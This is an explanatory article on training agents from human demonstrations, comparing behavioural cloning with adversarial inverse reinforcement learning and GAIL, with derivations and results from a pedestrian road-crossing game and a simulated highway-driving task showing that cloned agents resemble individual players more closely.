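# Human-likeness and performance in agents trained from human demonstrations: why adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can resemble people less than behavioural cloning

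## Learning from a reward, learning from people, and what it means to resemble them

In machine learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment, for example by moving a robot hand, playing a video game character, or walking a simulated pedestrian across a road. Engineers can train an agent by reinforcement learning, where it practises a task and receives a numerical reward based on what it does, or by imitation learning, where it learns from recordings of people doing the task. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide imitation learning into methods that replicate the recorded behaviour directly (behavioural cloning) and methods that try to learn the hidden objective behind it (inverse reinforcement learning). Any of these methods can produce an agent that does the task, but the agents behave differently, and the one that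 performs best is often not the one that acts most like a person.

### A pedestrian at the kerb

The terms are easiest to learn from an example. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) modelled 52 people who played a road-crossing game. The player sees the map from above and has 30 seconds to steer a figure to the top with the arrow keys. Each square of forward progress earns 5 points, and finishing earns 50 points for every second left. A collision with a car ends the round and deducts 100, 500 or 1,000 points, depending on the car's colour.

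The *state* is the information the agent has at one moment. Here it is a list of 113 numbers, 80 of which give the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. The others cover the time left, whether the next row is a road and how close the nearest crosswalks are. An *action* is one of five options: move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action in each state, usually by giving each action a probability, written $\pi(a|s)$. With a car two squares away, a cautious policy might give 0.7 to standing still, 0.2 to stepping back and 0.1 to going ahead.

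A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after an action, and the *return* is the sum of those rewards over the whole run, usually with later ones discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Kim and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value.

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions from a person. The 52 players played 5,803 recorded rounds, between 85 and 146 each. A *rollout* is a run in which the agent plays by itself, so its earlier moves, including its mistakes, determine which cars it meets next. On a demonstration, by contrast, the agent only has to choose actions in situations that a person got into.

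### Three ways to train the pedestrian

A reward-trained agent learns to collect as much return as it can. It plays many rounds, and after each batch the learning algorithm makes actions more probable if they led to more return than expected and less probable if they led to less. This requires a task reward and a simulator, but no human data. The reward determines how the agent makes every trade-off. In the crossing game, saving a second is worth 50 points and the worst collision loses 1,000, so an agent that maximises the score should accept at most a 5% extra risk of that collision to save a second (less, once the lost finishing bonus is counted). People at a keyboard may accept more or less risk than that. Kim and colleagues trained no agent on the score alone, but *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes a pedestrian that learns from a hand-written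 reward in the driving simulator CARLA. It earns 0.05 for each additional 1% of the crosswalk it covers, on top of rewards for crossing safely. The designers also added separate reward terms for realistic behaviour, so they had to decide in advance what realistic walking looks like and put numbers on it.

A cloned agent learns to predict what the person did. Training splits the demonstrations into pairs, each containing a state and the action the person took in it, and adjusts a neural network until it gives those actions high probability. This is ordinary supervised learning, which is also used to train networks to label photographs. It needs recorded actions, but no reward and no simulator. Osa and colleagues count ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project from the 1980s, among the earliest successes of imitation learning. Its network had one hidden layer of five units, mapped camera images to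 driving actions, and drove a vehicle across North America. The weakness of cloning is that the agent never practises, and nothing in its training measures whether the predicted moves get it across the road.

An agent trained by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns to maximise a reward, as any reward-trained agent does, but the algorithm infers that reward from human demonstrations. Since many rewards can explain the same behaviour, the algorithm also needs an assumption about how people turn reward into action. The usual assumption is that people are *soft-optimal*, meaning they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. If stepping out is worth one unit more than waiting, a soft-optimal pedestrian is about 2.7 times as likely to step out as to wait. The most relevant version of IRL here is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning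 (AIRL), which learns the reward and the policy together by training a classifier to tell human behaviour from the agent's. AIRL needs demonstrations and a simulator but in principle no task reward, though researchers sometimes add one.

### Doing well and being like a person

Performance is how well an agent does at the task, measured for example by its score or its *success rate*, the share of rounds it completes. Resemblance is how close its behaviour comes to that of particular people. In the rounds that Kim and colleagues held out for testing, the players reached the far side of the road 51.9% of the time, collided with a car 45.0% of the time and ran out of time 3.1% of the time. A perfect copy of these players would therefore collide in almost half its rounds, and an agent that never collided would perform much better but resemble them much less.

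*The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) points out that a child, a casual player and a professional play the same game quite differently, so "human-like" has no single meaning unless we specify which humans. Kim and colleagues deal with this by fitting a separate model to each of the 52 players.

### Measuring resemblance

Researchers measure resemblance in several ways, and the measures can rank the same agents differently.

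In the most direct test, researchers give the agent the state a person faced in each recorded decision and compare its choice with the person's, preferably using decisions the agent did not train on. *Action match*, or top-1 accuracy, is the share of decisions in which the agent's most probable action is the one the person took. This score needs a baseline, because an agent that always chose "up" in the crossing game would match about 41% of decisions, which is how often people go up.

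*Log-loss*, or negative log-likelihood (NLL), uses the probability that the agent gave to what the person did, even where some other action was its favourite:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi(a_i|s_i)$$

If the agent gave the person's actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, its log-loss is (0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.07. A lower score means a closer match to the person, and guessing uniformly among five actions scores 1.61. Confident mistakes raise log-loss sharply. A single human action to which the agent gave a one-in-a-million chance adds 13.8 to the sum, so an agent can pick the person's action fairly often and still have a terrible log-loss.

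Other measures come from rollouts. An *action rate* is the share of steps on which a player takes a given action. People stood still on 39.1% of steps in the test rounds, so an agent that stood still on 30% would be off by |0.300 − 0.391| = 0.091, and researchers average that difference over the five actions. The *outcome gap* is the absolute difference between the agent's success rate and the person's, so it doesn't indicate which is higher. For a person who succeeds half the time, an agent that succeeds in 70% of rounds and one that succeeds in 30% both have a gap of 0.2. A large outcome gap alone is therefore not evidence that an agent has become more skilful or less. Chance also widens the gap. Kim and colleagues had eight test rounds per person to compare with, and they calculate that an agent with exactly the person's true success rate would still have an expected gap of 0.122.

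Trajectory distances compare whole paths. *Dynamic time warping* lines up two sequences by stretching or squeezing time, without changing the order of events, and adds up the distances that remain under the best alignment $\psi$:

$$\text{DTW}(x,y) = \min_{\psi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\psi} \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert$$

*Buzz, Choose, Forget* (2025), a paper on bee-like decision making, explains that this measure is useful because it can compare sequences of different lengths. Suppose a person passes through rows 0, 0, 1, 2 and the agent through rows 0, 1, 2. The person took the same route but waited one step longer in row 0. The measure matches both of the person's zeros to the agent's single zero, so the distance is 0.

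*Wasserstein distance* ignores the order in which states are visited. It treats each party's visited states as a heap of sand and measures the least average distance the grains must travel to turn one heap into the other. If an agent splits its time evenly between rows 2 and 4, and a person splits theirs evenly between rows 3 and 5, the distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the agent walked a person's entire route backwards, the distance between their visited positions would be 0. This is a serious flaw for applications where sequence matters, which is why *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) uses time warping.

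Raw distances mean little from one task to another. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, therefore rescale them:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{agent}} - d_{\text{human}}}{d_{\text{random}} - d_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{human}}$ is the distance between human trajectories themselves, and $d_{\text{random}}$ is the distance from a randomly acting agent to the humans. A human scores 1 and a random agent scores 0. Distances of 20 for the agent, 10 for humans and 50 for the random agent give 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. Guo and colleagues applied this measure to a simulated robot hand. One of their reinforcement-learning agents opened a door in 96% of trials but scored −0.06 for the similarity of its time-warped states, making it slightly less human-like than a random agent. The videos support this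 low score, since they show the hand pressing the handle down with its back while pulling, without properly gripping anything.

The remaining option is to ask people. In a Turing-style test run by Guo and colleagues, 19 evaluators watched pairs of videos, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and picked the one they thought was human. An agent's win rate is the share of pairs in which it fooled the evaluator, so 50% would mean that evaluators could not tell the two apart. The algorithm behind the door-opener won 24% of its pairs over four tasks. One evaluator said of its performance on the door, "Its wrist performed a weird gesture and opened the door rudely." The best agent in the study won 39%. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) later reported a win rate of 43% with 22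 evaluators. The 43% probably overstates how human-like the agent's behaviour typically looks, because the clips came from each agent's five best runs out of 25.

A program can also judge whether a player is human. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network to distinguish human players from bots in a tactical war game. It reached an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of bots detected with the share of bot labels that are correct. AIRL uses a classifier of this general kind in its training loop.

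### Who wants a human-like agent

Game developers want believable characters to serve as opponents, teachers and partners, but skill alone does not make a character believable. Pixel-perfect aim and instant reactions are among the things that give bots away, according to Świechowski and Ślęzak. However, removing that precision often leaves a bot too weak to be believable.

Traffic researchers want simulated people so they can test decisions before anyone tries them on a street. *Human Behavior Simulation* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two purposes for simulating people, understanding human behaviour and providing an environment for decision-making, and mentions building design, traffic management and emergency planning among the applications. If the simulated pedestrians are too competent and dodge every car, an automated vehicle will look safer in the simulator than it would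 be among the people who played the crossing game.

Psychologists have a different reason for wanting models that resemble people. Kim and colleagues want a model of each individual whose fitted parameters reveal something about that person, such as how far ahead they plan, and they check those parameters against questionnaires on anxiety and impulsivity. A model that matches the person's overall success rate but makes different decisions along the way is not much use for this.

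Human-likeness may also matter in machines that work next to people. Guo and colleagues argue that a robot with human-like movements could be safer and easier to trust, and Luqman and colleagues write that jerky, unnatural motion erodes trust. This is plausible, since a partner who moves in familiar ways is easier to predict, but both papers offer it only as motivation. Their experiments tested whether evaluators found the motion human, not whether people worked better alongside the machine. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge a possible misuse, cheating in competitive games.

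### Imitation that ends up less human than copying

Someone might well choose inverse reinforcement learning for any of these purposes because it is meant to infer the person's goal, whereas behavioural cloning copies their key presses. Inferring the goal sounds like a deeper kind of imitation, and one more likely to work in new situations.

In the test rounds of the crossing game, however, Kim and colleagues' behavioural clones matched 68.9% of people's decisions, and standard AIRL agents matched 54.9%. Yet the AIRL agents' success rate was 27.0 percentage points above that of the people they learned from, while the clones' was 13.6 points below it.

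The AIRL agents' gain in success and their loss of resemblance to people are separate findings, since an agent can become less like people and get worse at the task, or get better at it while still behaving like them. Part of the agents' success may come from a reward they received for the task itself at the end of each round, in addition to the reward inferred from people. This task reward was positive for getting across and negative for a collision or a timeout. The loss of resemblance is more surprising, because AIRL training rewards the agent for behaving in ways that a classifier cannot tell from a person's.

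## How AIRL turns demonstrations into a reward and a policy

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which trains two neural networks against each other. The policy chooses the agent's actions, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an action in a given state came from a person rather than the agent. The agent's reward increases with that estimate, so the agent gets the most reward for actions that people take more often than it currently does. Once the agent's behaviour changes, the old estimates are out of date, so the algorithm alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy for many rounds.

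### One round of training

A round starts with rollouts of the current policy. The algorithm then trains the discriminator on a mixture of the agent's steps from those rollouts and recorded human steps. In AIRL the discriminator has a particular form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a|s)}$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent itself gives to the action. The algorithm already knows this number and simply fills it in, so the only part left to learn is $f$, a network that takes a state and an action and outputs a score. Training adjusts $f$ to minimise the usual loss for a two-way classifier:

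$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\log D(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

According to its manual page, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, the software library imitation uses batches with equal numbers of agent and human steps and, by default, updates the discriminator twice per round.

The discriminator's output then becomes a reward, $\log D - \log(1 - D)$. Both terms have the same denominator, which cancels:

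$$\log \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi} - \log \frac{\pi}{e^{f} + \pi} = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a|s)$$

Suppose a car is two squares away and the person follows the cautious policy from the earlier example, while the agent is still reckless and goes ahead 60% of the time. If the two get into this state equally often, the best possible discriminator gives these values:

| Action | Person | Agent | $D$ | $f$ | Reward $f - \log \pi$ |
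|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | −0.36 | +0.85 |
| Step back | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.67 | −1.61 | +0.69 |
| Go ahead | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.14 | −2.30 | −1.79 |

The agent gains by standing still or stepping back more often, and loses by going ahead. In each row, $f$ is the logarithm of the person's probability (ln 0.7 = −0.36). The agent's own probabilities affect the reward only through the $-\log \pi$ term, which is large for actions the agent rarely takes. This term stops the agent from always choosing the highest-scoring action. If the agent stood still every time, it would earn −0.36 − 0 = −0.36 per step in this state, which is worse than the 0 it would earn by matching the person's probabilities.

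The round ends with reinforcement learning on this reward. Any standard method will do; Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which keeps each change to the policy small. Since the return covers the whole run, the agent can accept a poor reward now to reach states with higher rewards later. The next round then begins with fresh rollouts. Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on agent data from the previous 20 rounds, because a discriminator trained only on data from the latest policy can stop detecting what was wrong with earlier ones.

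The table assumed that the person and the agent get into the state equally often. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, work out the general case. With the best possible discriminator,

$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{human}}(a|s) + \log \frac{\rho_{\text{human}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{agent}}(s)}$$

where $\rho(s)$ is how often each party visits the state. If people stand at a certain crosswalk twice as often as the agent does, every action at that crosswalk scores an extra ln 2 = 0.69. The agent therefore has a reason to go where people go, in addition to a reason to do what they do there. Behavioural cloning has nothing like this second term.

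### Splitting the score into a reward and a shaping term

So far $f$ is a good training signal but not much of an account of what the person wants. In the example it amounts to "going ahead here is worth −2.30", with no mention of reaching the other side of the road. To get something closer to a goal, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $g$ is the reward that the algorithm is meant to recover, $s'$ is the next state, and the terms with $h$ are a *shaping term*. Shaping pays the agent for progress along the way without changing which policy is best. Suppose $h$ counts the rows a pedestrian has crossed and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Moving from row 2 to row 3 earns 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97, and going back earns 0.99 × 2 − 3 = −1.02, so an agent can't profit by walking to and fro. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, and what remains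 depends only on where the run started and ended:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T h(s_T) - h(s_0)$$

An observer can't tell from behaviour in one environment whether the person cares about each row crossed or only about reaching the far side, because both rewards lead to the same best policy. Rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. If someone rewired the arrow keys so that "up" moved the figure down, a reward for pressing "up" would send the agent the wrong way, while a reward for being on the far side would still lead it across.

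Fu and colleagues fix this by making $g$ depend on the state alone, so that anything specific to actions has to go into the shaping term. They prove that, if each action has a fixed result and the true reward also depends only on the state, a perfectly trained $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant. The proof also needs a technical condition on how the states connect. In a toy problem with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. The version with a *state-action reward*, where $g$ also depends on the action, learned something closer to a record of the demonstrator's preferences. When the researchers changed what the actions did, a policy trained on that reward did only slightly better than choosing at random.

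They found the same pattern in a simulated maze and with a four-legged robot called the ant. In the maze, the demonstrations passed a wall on its left side, and the researchers then moved the opening to the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. For the ant, they shrank and disabled two front legs after learning the reward on the intact body. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the body and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and one copied from the intact ant scored −58.8 and failed to move forward.

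But a state-only reward makes exact copying harder. At the left edge of the map, pressing "left" leads to the same next state as doing nothing, so both actions must get the same score, even if people often stand still there and never press into the edge. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that state-only AIRL can't recover a true reward that depends on actions, such as those in locomotion tasks, which usually penalise large movements. A researcher should therefore restrict $g$ to states only when having a reward that carries over to new environments matters more than copying a person as closely as possible. Kim and colleagues used a state-action reward with shaping for standard AIRL in the crossing game, so a state-only restriction cannot be why those agents matched people less often than the clones did.

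### How GAIL differs

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, uses the same alternation between a discriminator and a policy, but its discriminator is an ordinary classifier, without the formula that separates $f$ from the agent's own probabilities. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) gives GAIL's reward as $\log D$, plus a bonus for keeping the policy varied, whose weight the engineer sets. In the example above, standing still would earn ln 0.70 = −0.36 under GAIL, compared with +0.85 under AIRL. $\log D$ is always negative, whereas AIRL's reward is positive wherever people do something more often than the agent.

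GAIL and AIRL also differ in what is left after training. Once the agent matches the person perfectly, no classifier can tell them apart better than chance, so $D$ is 0.5 everywhere. GAIL's reward is then the same for every action in every state, and a new agent would learn nothing from it. AIRL's full reward, $f - \log \pi$, is also constant, at zero. But the policy gives $\log \pi$, so that term can be removed, and the remaining $f$ still ranks the actions. This is why AIRL counts as inverse reinforcement learning, while GAIL gives only a policy.

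### What perfect training would produce

If $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, then $\exp f$ must equal $\pi$, and the agent's policy must be the person's. Fu and colleagues conclude that at this optimum

$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{human}}(a|s)$$

Kim and colleagues argue that people have limited foresight, whereas AIRL's reinforcement learning step maximises reward over the whole future. With this particular $f$, that step still does not turn a short-sighted person's reward into far-sighted behaviour.

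To see why, take the definition of a soft-optimal agent. It rests on two quantities, the soft value of an action, $Q$, and the soft value of a state, $V$:

$$Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)$$

$V$ works like a maximum over the action values, with some added value for having options. For example, a state with two actions each worth 0 has a value of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

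Now guess that $V$ is zero in every state. The future term drops out, which leaves $Q(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{human}}(a|s)$. Put this into the formula for $V$:

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\left(\log \pi_{\text{human}}(a|s)\right) = \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{human}}(a|s) = \log 1 = 0$$

The guess is consistent, and with a discount below 1 these equations have only one solution, so it is the right one. The policy follows:

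$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\left(\log \pi_{\text{human}}(a|s) - 0\right) = \pi_{\text{human}}(a|s)$$

Every state has a soft value of zero for this agent, so it gains nothing by planning ahead. For example, a person who considers only the next step might step out 60% of the time and wait 40% of the time when a car is three steps away. The scores are then ln 0.6 = −0.51 for stepping out and ln 0.4 = −0.92 for waiting. Stepping out is likely to lead to a collision, but the square in front of the car and the kerb both have a soft value of zero, so the agent also steps out 60% of the time and collides as often as the person does.

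So assuming that people are soft-optimal does no harm in the ideal case, because any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for the reward $\log \pi$, whatever thinking produced it. As Kim and colleagues note, many combinations of a reward and a way of planning can explain the same behaviour. For example, a person's behaviour can be explained as pursuing their real goals one step at a time or as pursuing $\log \pi_{\text{human}}$ over an unlimited future.

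The result depends on several conditions:

- The score $f$ can take any value for each state and action. A state-only reward generally breaks this.
- The policy network can represent the person's choice probabilities, and the person never rules an action out completely, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The page for imitation accordingly requires a demonstrator whose actions vary at random.
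- The state includes everything the person was responding to. Otherwise the agent can at best reproduce the person's average behaviour over situations that look alike to it.
- The demonstrations are unlimited, so the discriminator compares the agent with the person's actual probabilities and not with a small sample of choices.
- Optimisation is perfect. The discriminator is as good as it can be, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the reward it supplies.
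- The agent maximises $f - \log \pi$ and nothing else. This excludes a separate task reward, such as the one Kim and colleagues gave their agents at the end of each round. It also fixes the weight of the $-\log \pi$ term, because too much of it makes the agent more random than the person and too little makes it more decisive.

Real training satisfies these only approximately.

### Which errors each method penalises

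Behavioural cloning would also reproduce the person exactly if it had unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Any difference between cloning and AIRL therefore comes from what each method does when an exact match is out of reach. Ghasemipour and colleagues compare them by writing both as attempts to minimise a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

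$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The order matters, because the average runs over what $p$ does. Cloning minimises the *forward* divergence, with the person first, averaged over the states that the person visited:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{human}}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{human}}(\cdot|s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot|s)\right)\right]$$

Apart from a constant, this is the log-loss on the demonstrations. AIRL minimises the *reverse* divergence, with the agent first, between the frequencies $\rho(s,a)$ with which each party visits a state and takes an action in it:

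$$\text{KL}\left(\rho_{\text{agent}}(s,a) \,\|\, \rho_{\text{human}}(s,a)\right)$$

The best possible discriminator is $D = \rho_{\text{human}} / (\rho_{\text{human}} + \rho_{\text{agent}})$, so the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$ equals $\log \rho_{\text{human}} - \log \rho_{\text{agent}}$. Averaged over the agent's own behaviour, this reward is minus the reverse KL divergence, so an agent that maximises the reward minimises this divergence. GAIL instead minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two.

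The person in the earlier example stands still, steps back and goes ahead with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and never goes left. Suppose one agent stands still with probability 0.78, steps back with probability 0.22 and never goes ahead. Its reverse divergence is only 0.105, but its forward divergence is infinite because the person sometimes goes ahead. A second agent behaves like the person 90% of the time and goes left the other 10%. Its forward divergence is 0.105, but its reverse divergence is infinite because the person never goes left. Cloning minimises the forward divergence, so it has to cover everything people do, even if the agent then also does some things they don't. AIRL minimises the reverse divergence, so it has to avoid what people don't do but can drop a rare human behaviour with only a small increase in divergence. If that behaviour is stepping out in front of cars, dropping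 it makes the agent both safer and less like the person.

This difference matters most when the policy has a restricted shape. Many robot policies choose a continuous action, such as a steering angle, from a single bell curve. If half the demonstrators swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, the forward divergence favours a wide curve centred on the obstacle, while the reverse divergence favours picking a side. Arenz and Neumann point out that an agent that picks a side may lack the demonstrator's variety but avoids actions unlike anything in the demonstrations. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) report in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that a method based on the reverse divergence imitated such split behaviour more reliably than cloning or GAIL. This kind of averaging is less of a concern in the crossing game, which has only five actions, because a network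 can assign them any probabilities.

The other difference is where each method looks for errors. The reverse divergence breaks into two parts:

$$\text{KL}\left(\rho_{\text{agent}}(s) \,\|\, \rho_{\text{human}}(s)\right) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{agent}}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{human}}(\cdot|s)\right)\right]$$

The left-hand part measures whether the agent goes where people go, and the right-hand part measures whether it acts as they do once there. An imperfect agent can improve one while worsening the other. For example, if it has drifted to a part of the road where people rarely stand, AIRL may reward it for walking back at once, even if a person there would most likely have waited. Walking back would make its path more human, although its actions would match people's less closely. Cloning never makes this trade-off, because its training includes no states that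 the agent reached through its own actions.

To find out which difference matters more, Ghasemipour and colleagues built a version of AIRL that minimises the forward divergence over states and actions, and compared it with AIRL and cloning on four simulated bodies. With four demonstrations of the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and the forward version 7,924. For the ant, the scores were 82, 6,024 and 6,607. Both adversarial methods scored far higher than cloning, although they minimise the divergence in opposite directions, so the researchers credit the gain to matching the states the demonstrator visited. They leave open whether the direction matters, and say that testing it would need demonstrators who do the same task in several distinct ways. The comparison also put cloning at a disadvantage, because the researchers kept only every twentieth step of each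 demonstration. Because it measured scores, the comparison explains why adversarial methods can perform better, but doesn't show whether they behave more like the demonstrator.

Fu and colleagues originally justified AIRL as a way of making the demonstrations as probable as possible, which is a forward objective. Arenz and Neumann show that this argument holds only once the agent already matches the demonstrator exactly. They instead justify AIRL by showing that, with the best possible discriminator, any policy update that improves the agent's total of $f - \log \pi$ also reduces the reverse divergence, however large the update. So an agent that increases its AIRL reward should get closer to people by that measure, but it could still get further from them by log-loss.

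### The 2017 experiments

Fu and colleagues also tested AIRL as a plain imitation method, on four standard control tasks that stayed the same between training and testing. They gave each algorithm 50 demonstrations from a program they had trained with TRPO on the task's true reward, which they withheld from the algorithms. The scores below are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Demonstrator | AIRL | AIRL, state-only reward | GAIL |
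|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −226.0 |
| Ant | 1,537.9 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,358.7 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 140.2 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,811.2 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,642.8 |

AIRL with a state-action reward came close to the demonstrator on most tasks and did about as well as GAIL. This was notable in 2017, when many researchers thought that inferring a reward was an indirect and inefficient way to imitate. The state-only version did much worse on the half-cheetah, which is expected if the true reward there depends on actions.

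These experiments are good evidence that AIRL can learn a task from demonstrations without seeing the task's reward. They are very weak evidence that AIRL resembles its demonstrator, and no evidence that it resembles people. The researchers reported no action match, log-loss or distance between trajectories, and they did not compare AIRL with behavioural cloning.

The test was also easier than imitating a person would be, because the demonstrator was a program trained to maximise a reward. Such a program nearly fits AIRL's assumptions about demonstrators. There are fewer ways to behave near the top score, so an agent that scores higher also tends to resemble the program more closely. Human players of the crossing game reach the far side about half the time, so an agent that succeeds more often must do something they don't.

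## The case that copying actions gives the closest resemblance

The simplest way to build an agent that does what a particular person would do is to train it on what that person did. Behavioural cloning lowers the agent's log-loss on recorded human decisions, and log-loss on new decisions is one of the standard measures of resemblance. Better training therefore brings closer resemblance unless the agent merely memorises its training rounds, whereas AIRL has no such direct link between training and resemblance.

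Cloning also doesn't need a theory of what people want or how they plan. Suppose a player steps out in front of slow cars 30% of the time. She may enjoy the risk, misjudge the gap or be distracted. Whatever the cause, inverse reinforcement learning has to express the behaviour as a reward that a soft-optimal planner would pursue, while a clone learns to step out with probability 0.3. Like AIRL, cloning needs enough data and a state that includes whatever she was responding to.

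A clone also learns people's mistakes. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) lists lower sensitivity to suboptimal demonstrations among AIRL's advantages. Although this helps when the goal is a good driver, it is a drawback when the goal is to copy the people in the crossing game, including their collisions.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) argues the opposite, using the example of a very talented Go player. A clone of this player may reach a losing position unlike anything in its training data, whereas an agent trained by inverse reinforcement learning can learn by trial and error to win from there. The talented player would probably find a way to win too, so trial and error makes the agent more like the player. But a weak player would usually lose from the same position, so an agent that learned to win from it would resemble the weak player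 less.

### Two games and 99 people

Kim and colleagues compared these methods on the same human data, from two games. Jeong and Ahn, in *A naturalistic reinforcement learning paradigm for characterizing real-world risky behavior*, describe the crossing game as a way to bring out differences in risk-taking. Players can walk to a crosswalk, where approaching cars yield, or take more risk by crossing between cars. The players in Kim and colleagues' data earned a bonus of up to about $3.60 for their score, which gave them a reason to try hard. The game reads the keyboard every tenth of a second. A step forward takes 0.4 seconds and a step of standing still takes 0.1, so one second of hesitation is recorded as ten decisions to stand still.

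The highway data come from Lee, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*. They recruited 47 students aged 18 to 33 at Seoul National University and asked them to drive a simulated car as fast as possible without crashing. The arrow keys change speed or lane. Every 0.2 seconds the player scores

$$0.2 \times \left(\frac{\text{speed}}{10}\right)^2$$

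so doubling the speed quadruples the score. A crash costs 200 points and ends the round, and the fuel lasts 60 seconds. At the top speed of 120, a player earns 200 points in about 1.4 seconds, so the main cost of an early crash is the lost driving time. Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether impulsive people drive differently, and they fitted an AIRL model to each student to find out.

Kim and colleagues reused this data and counted a round as *cleared* if the player overtook all 35 other cars. The students cleared 16.0% of the 4,089 recorded rounds and crashed in 72.4%.

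For both games, the researchers trained a separate agent on each person's data with each method. For testing, they held out eight of the 40 maps that the crossing players had in common and four of the 22 highway traffic scenarios. They chose the test maps and scenarios before evaluating any model and balanced them for difficulty. A typical crossing player provided about 4,500 decisions for training and 360 for testing, and a typical driver provided about 8,300 for training and 1,000 for testing.

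The clones and the AIRL policies used networks of the same size, with two hidden layers of 32 units, so a larger policy network can't explain a difference between those two methods. AIRL also had far more experience to learn from. Besides using the human recordings, each AIRL agent practised the crossing game for 20,000 training rounds of 512 steps, about 10 million steps in total. The researchers trained each method three times to see how much the results depended on chance, except for AIRL on the highway, which they trained twice. Each agent then played on the held-out maps, for 200 rounds per person in the crossing game and 150 on the highway.

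### Predicting what people did

The table gives averages over people and training runs. On the highway, the outcome gap compares how often the agent and the person cleared the road.

| Game | Method | Action match | Log-loss | Action-rate deviation | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Cloning | 0.689 | 0.948 | 0.024 | 0.190 |
| Crossing | AIRL | 0.549 | 15.67 | 0.066 | 0.280 |
| Crossing | GAIL | 0.460 | 14.22 | 0.093 | 0.506 |
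| Highway | Cloning | 0.794 | 0.617 | 0.023 | 0.141 |
| Highway | AIRL | 0.629 | 4.422 | 0.031 | 0.123 |
| Highway | GAIL | 0.611 | 5.761 | 0.074 | 0.146 |

The clones did best on every measure in the crossing game and on every highway measure except the outcome gap. Their lead in action match was much larger than the variation between training runs. In the crossing game, the clones' average match ranged from 68.8% to 69.1% over three training runs, and AIRL's from 54.4% to 55.3%.

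The clone's lead over standard AIRL also holds for individual players. Kim and colleagues compared both methods with their own variant of AIRL, which limits how far ahead the agent plans. For all 52 crossing players, the variant had a lower log-loss than standard AIRL and a higher one than the clone, so the clone had a lower log-loss than standard AIRL for every player. By the same reasoning, the clone matched the actions of at least 50 of them better than standard AIRL did.

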